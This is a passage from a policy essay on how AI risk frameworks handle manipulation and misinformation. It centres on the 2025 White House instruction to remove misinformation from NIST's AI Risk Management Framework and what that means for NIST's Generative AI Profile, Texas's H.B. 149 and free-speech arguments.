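That second group matters for the four-premise argument because a forged warning of a missile attack might need to deceive only a few military officers for a few minutes. It could contribute to a catastrophe without changing public opinion or weakening trust in newspapers. The objection that AI has not been shown to change millions of people's beliefs would not apply, although the officers would presumably check the warning against other sources.

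The AI Act defines systemic risk partly by its effects on fundamental rights and society as a whole, and the Code mentions damage to democratic processes. A campaign that distorted an election could qualify even if nobody died, so the EU's inclusion of manipulation does not imply that manipulation could kill thousands of people. Google and OpenAI have both signed the Code, so each has agreed to assess manipulation regardless of whether its own framework covers it.

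OpenAI meets this commitment in its Frontier Governance Framework, which lists harmful manipulation, including election interference and influence operations, alongside CBRN weapons. OpenAI almost certainly included manipulation because of the EU Code, since California's definition of catastrophic risk has no category for it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still treats persuasion as outside its criteria. The two documents are compatible because they define severe harm differently, and the financial threshold in the Preparedness Framework is more than a hundred times higher.

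The newer document also shows that a place on such a list is a poor guide to a risk's importance. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and defines three tiers of capability for each. It does neither for manipulation, and calls its approach to that risk "exploratory". It believes that measures such as monitoring a model after release may address these risks better than testing the model beforehand.

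### Accidental falsehoods

All these frameworks concern the ability to influence people, so they cover true statements as well as false ones. They place much less emphasis on unintended false statements. An ordinary hallucination is not a "strategic distortion" under the EU Code, and Google DeepMind's definition refers to misuse.

The argument from epistemic security has no such exception. Suppose a new disease appears and a popular chatbot wrongly tells millions of people they can safely stop isolating after two days. That answer could spread the disease as effectively as a propagandist's lie, and perhaps more so if people trust the chatbot. A developer could test for such errors by asking its model about past outbreaks, using only the information available in their first weeks. The test would measure accuracy, which developers usually treat as a matter of product quality.

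## The US instruction to remove misinformation from NIST's framework

NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce, so the White House can tell it what its guidance should cover. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the AI guidance that became the Profile. In July 2025 President Trump's administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation from its AI Risk Management Framework.

These instructions concern two separate documents, which are easy to confuse because the Profile's full title begins with the name of the framework. It matters which document the second instruction covers, because NIST describes confabulation and information integrity in the Profile.

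### The two decisions of 2025

The older document is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a guide for any kind of AI. Congress called for it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. According to the *AI Risk Management Framework* page in NIST's online resource centre, more than 240 organisations worked with the agency on the guide over 18 months.

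Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order had instructed NIST to write the Profile, but NIST had published the final text six months before the revocation. Use of the Profile had always been voluntary, so the revocation removed no legal duty to follow it. The revocation affected the framework even less, because NIST had published the framework nine months before the order.

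A copy of NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) saved in January 2025 describes the Profile as "developed in part to fulfill" Biden's order. A later copy still lists the Profile but does not mention the order, possibly because the order had been revoked.

The second decision came on 23 July 2025, when the White House published America's AI Action Plan. The plan recommends over 90 actions, more than 25 of which name NIST. One tells NIST to revise the framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change", according to the copy of the plan in AGORA, a database of AI policies (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

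### Where the words occur

The executive summary of the framework, which NIST reprints online, does not contain the words "misinformation" or "disinformation". It describes the risks of AI in general terms, as possible harm to individuals, organisations, society and the planet.

The Profile contains both words. The table gives a hand count of them, leaving out the reference list.

| Part of the Profile | "Misinformation" | "Disinformation" |
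|---|---|---|
| Introduction to the risks | 0 | 1 |
| Section on information integrity | 2 | 6 |
| Suggested actions | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 8 |

NIST also uses the phrase "dis- and mis-information" once, in its one-sentence summary of information integrity. More than half of the uses are on a single page, and the section on confabulation has none.

As written, the instruction does not cover the Profile. The Action Plan names only the framework, and NIST describes its task as revising "the NIST AI RMF (1.0)". However, the instruction's purpose would apply at least as well to the Profile, where NIST discusses misinformation by name. NIST could revise the Profile without a new instruction, and may have to, because it arranged the Profile's suggested actions under the framework's subcategories, which a new edition of the framework could renumber or remove.

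The instruction is also unclear about what counts as a reference. It lists misinformation but not disinformation, so if NIST applied it literally to the Profile, NIST would delete the term for accidental falsehoods and keep the term for deliberate ones. Misinformation is the only one of the White House's three listed subjects that the Profile mentions by the same name. The Profile never uses the phrase "climate change", but it has a risk category for environmental impacts, which could count as a reference to that subject.

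### A revision in progress

White House officials expected agencies to carry out the plan within six to twelve months, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. That would have meant a new framework by July 2026.

In slides from March 2026, NIST listed the instruction to remove misinformation among its tasks and put a revised framework under the heading "Looking Ahead" (NIST, 2026). In late August, 13 months after the Action Plan, NIST's website still had a notice that a revised version was in progress and still offered extracts from the 2023 text.

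The Profile remained available throughout. NIST still had a publication record for it in April 2026 that did not mark it as withdrawn, and was still providing a citation for it in August.

The Profile also has a legal use that does not depend on Biden's order. In June 2025, a month before the Action Plan, Texas enacted H.B. 149, which prohibits certain uses of AI, such as developing a system to encourage people to harm themselves. The law took effect in January 2026. Under one of its defences, a company is not liable for a violation it discovers through an internal review if it substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's Profile or another recognised framework for managing AI risk.

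Because H.B. 149 refers to the "most recent version" of the Profile, NIST could change what Texas expects of companies without a vote in the Texas legislature. If a new version did not cover misinformation, a company could ignore the subject and still qualify for the defence. The direct effect would probably be small, because H.B. 149 does not prohibit misinformation as such.

### The free-speech objection

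The Action Plan places the instruction under a heading about protecting free speech and American values. In AGORA's copy, the plan briefly argues that because AI will have a large role in education, work and the media, developers should build it with freedom of expression in mind and government policy should not interfere. It adds that AI the federal government buys should reflect "truth rather than social engineering agendas".

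Trump signed Executive Order 14149 on the day he revoked Biden's order on AI. In it, he accused the previous administration of using the fight against misinformation and disinformation as a pretext for pressing social media companies to suppress lawful speech. On this view, "misinformation" is a dangerous word for a government to use, because officials can apply it to opinions they dislike.

American law gives the objection some support. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to treat false statements in general as unprotected by the First Amendment. Claims that officials call false may also turn out to be true, especially early in a crisis, when the evidence is poor.

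The Profile is voluntary and does not identify any claim as false. A hospital that uses it decides for itself which statements to check. Voluntary guidance can still have some influence on companies, as the Texas defence illustrates. Among other actions, NIST suggests filtering out "inappropriate, harmful, false, illegal, or violent content". A company that wanted legal protection might install a stricter filter than it otherwise would, and its users might then be unable to get help writing about a disputed subject.

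The free-speech objection is much weaker for errors that nobody wants to defend. If a chatbot invents a patient's allergy, a doctor who corrects the record is not censoring anyone's opinion. NIST's use of "misinformation" covers such errors as well as contested political claims, so removing the category to protect political speech would also remove the term for many ordinary errors.

Critics have also questioned whether the administration was keeping government out of judgements about truth. On the day the Action Plan came out, Trump signed an order on the language models that federal agencies may buy. Fenwick's *Trump Administration Releases Sweeping AI Action Plan* quotes the order's rule that developers must not intentionally encode "partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's output, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. That August, the Electronic Frontier Foundation,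 an American digital rights group, argued that the order would pressure AI companies to make their models fit the administration's ideology.

The administration can partly answer its critics, since a government has to set some standards for what it buys. The order also tells officials to avoid excessive detail and let vendors comply in different ways. But someone still has to decide whether a model's answer is accurate or ideological. A company that sells the same model to the government and the public may adjust it for everyone, because maintaining two versions costs more.

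The Action Plan also asks NIST to evaluate Chinese models for agreement with Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points. NIST's March 2026 slides list "DeepSeek Models Advance CCP Narratives" as completed work. Testing a foreign model for a foreign government's propaganda is different from discouraging Americans from expressing an opinion, but it still requires NIST to decide which statements are propaganda. Many of those statements would count as disinformation under the Profile's definition.

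The law firm Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) warns that organisations relying on the framework may have to supplement it to keep protecting themselves against the risks NIST removes. A large bank could write its own policy on false information, but this would be harder for a small clinic that uses NIST's guidance because it has no specialists.

### Evidence and political judgement

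The Action Plan bases its case on free expression and the proper role of government, which are political questions. It offers no evidence that misinformation is rare or harmless. Someone could accept every finding about false medical advice and propaganda and still think a federal agency should not handle the subject, or consider the evidence of harm weak and still want NIST to keep the category so that companies keep looking for problems.

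In the Profile itself, NIST gave a different reason for changing its list. It planned to add risks in future editions as the technology developed and "empirical evidence indicates additional risks". Under that approach, research showing that generative AI makes little difference to misinformation would be a persuasive reason to remove misinformation from the list. Some studies point that way, including those that found AI-generated propaganda had little effect, but the White House did not cite them.

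Politics also influenced the original list, through Biden's order and the White House definition of information integrity. NIST included only risks with some evidence behind them, but many real harms could have met that standard, and the administration in office influenced which ones NIST studied and what it called them.

NIST never scored the risks in its framework, so removing misinformation does not rank it below the others. A company that read the revised framework as a ranking might conclude that false information became less dangerous in July 2025, although the way language models work did not change that month.

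### What would remain without the word

NIST could remove "misinformation" from the Profile and keep most of the content. In the section on information integrity, NIST writes "false, inaccurate, or misleading content", followed by "misinformation" in brackets. Deleting the bracketed word would not change the meaning of the sentence. One suggested action is to check output for potential misinformation, where "false statements" would work equally well.

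Other parts would need no editing, because NIST covers confabulation, phishing and fraudulent impersonation without using the word "misinformation". The filter for false content, which seems to be the NIST suggestion most likely to worry defenders of free speech, would also remain, as would an action on fact-checking. Answering the free-speech objection would require changing these actions, because deleting the word elsewhere would not affect them.

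Much of NIST's advice on information integrity is about the provenance of content, not its truth. A watermark can help identify a picture as AI-generated without anyone deciding whether its message is true. Advice of this kind is easier to reconcile with the free-speech objection, but it would not help with a genuine photograph under a false caption, or with a wrong answer that everyone knows a chatbot wrote.

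The administration is still concerned about some kinds of falsehood. The Action Plan asks NIST to consider developing a formal guideline and a voluntary benchmark for detecting deepfakes in legal evidence. As of March 2026, NIST planned to release the first test materials that September so that forensic examiners could assess suspected fakes consistently. A forged recording in a trial can mislead a jury much as one on social media can mislead voters, but courts already have rules and judges for deciding whether evidence is genuine.

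The spread of honest mistakes would be the hardest harm to describe without the word "misinformation". "Confabulation" covers a chatbot's false answer and "fraud" covers a criminal's lie, but neither covers thousands of people forwarding a false health claim because they believe it. NIST could accurately call this "the unintentional spread of false content", but a company would be less likely to use that phrase as a checklist heading or make one employee responsible for the problem. Without the heading, the company might still test its chatbot for errors and its email for scams, but have nobody assigned to find out how far a mistake had spread.
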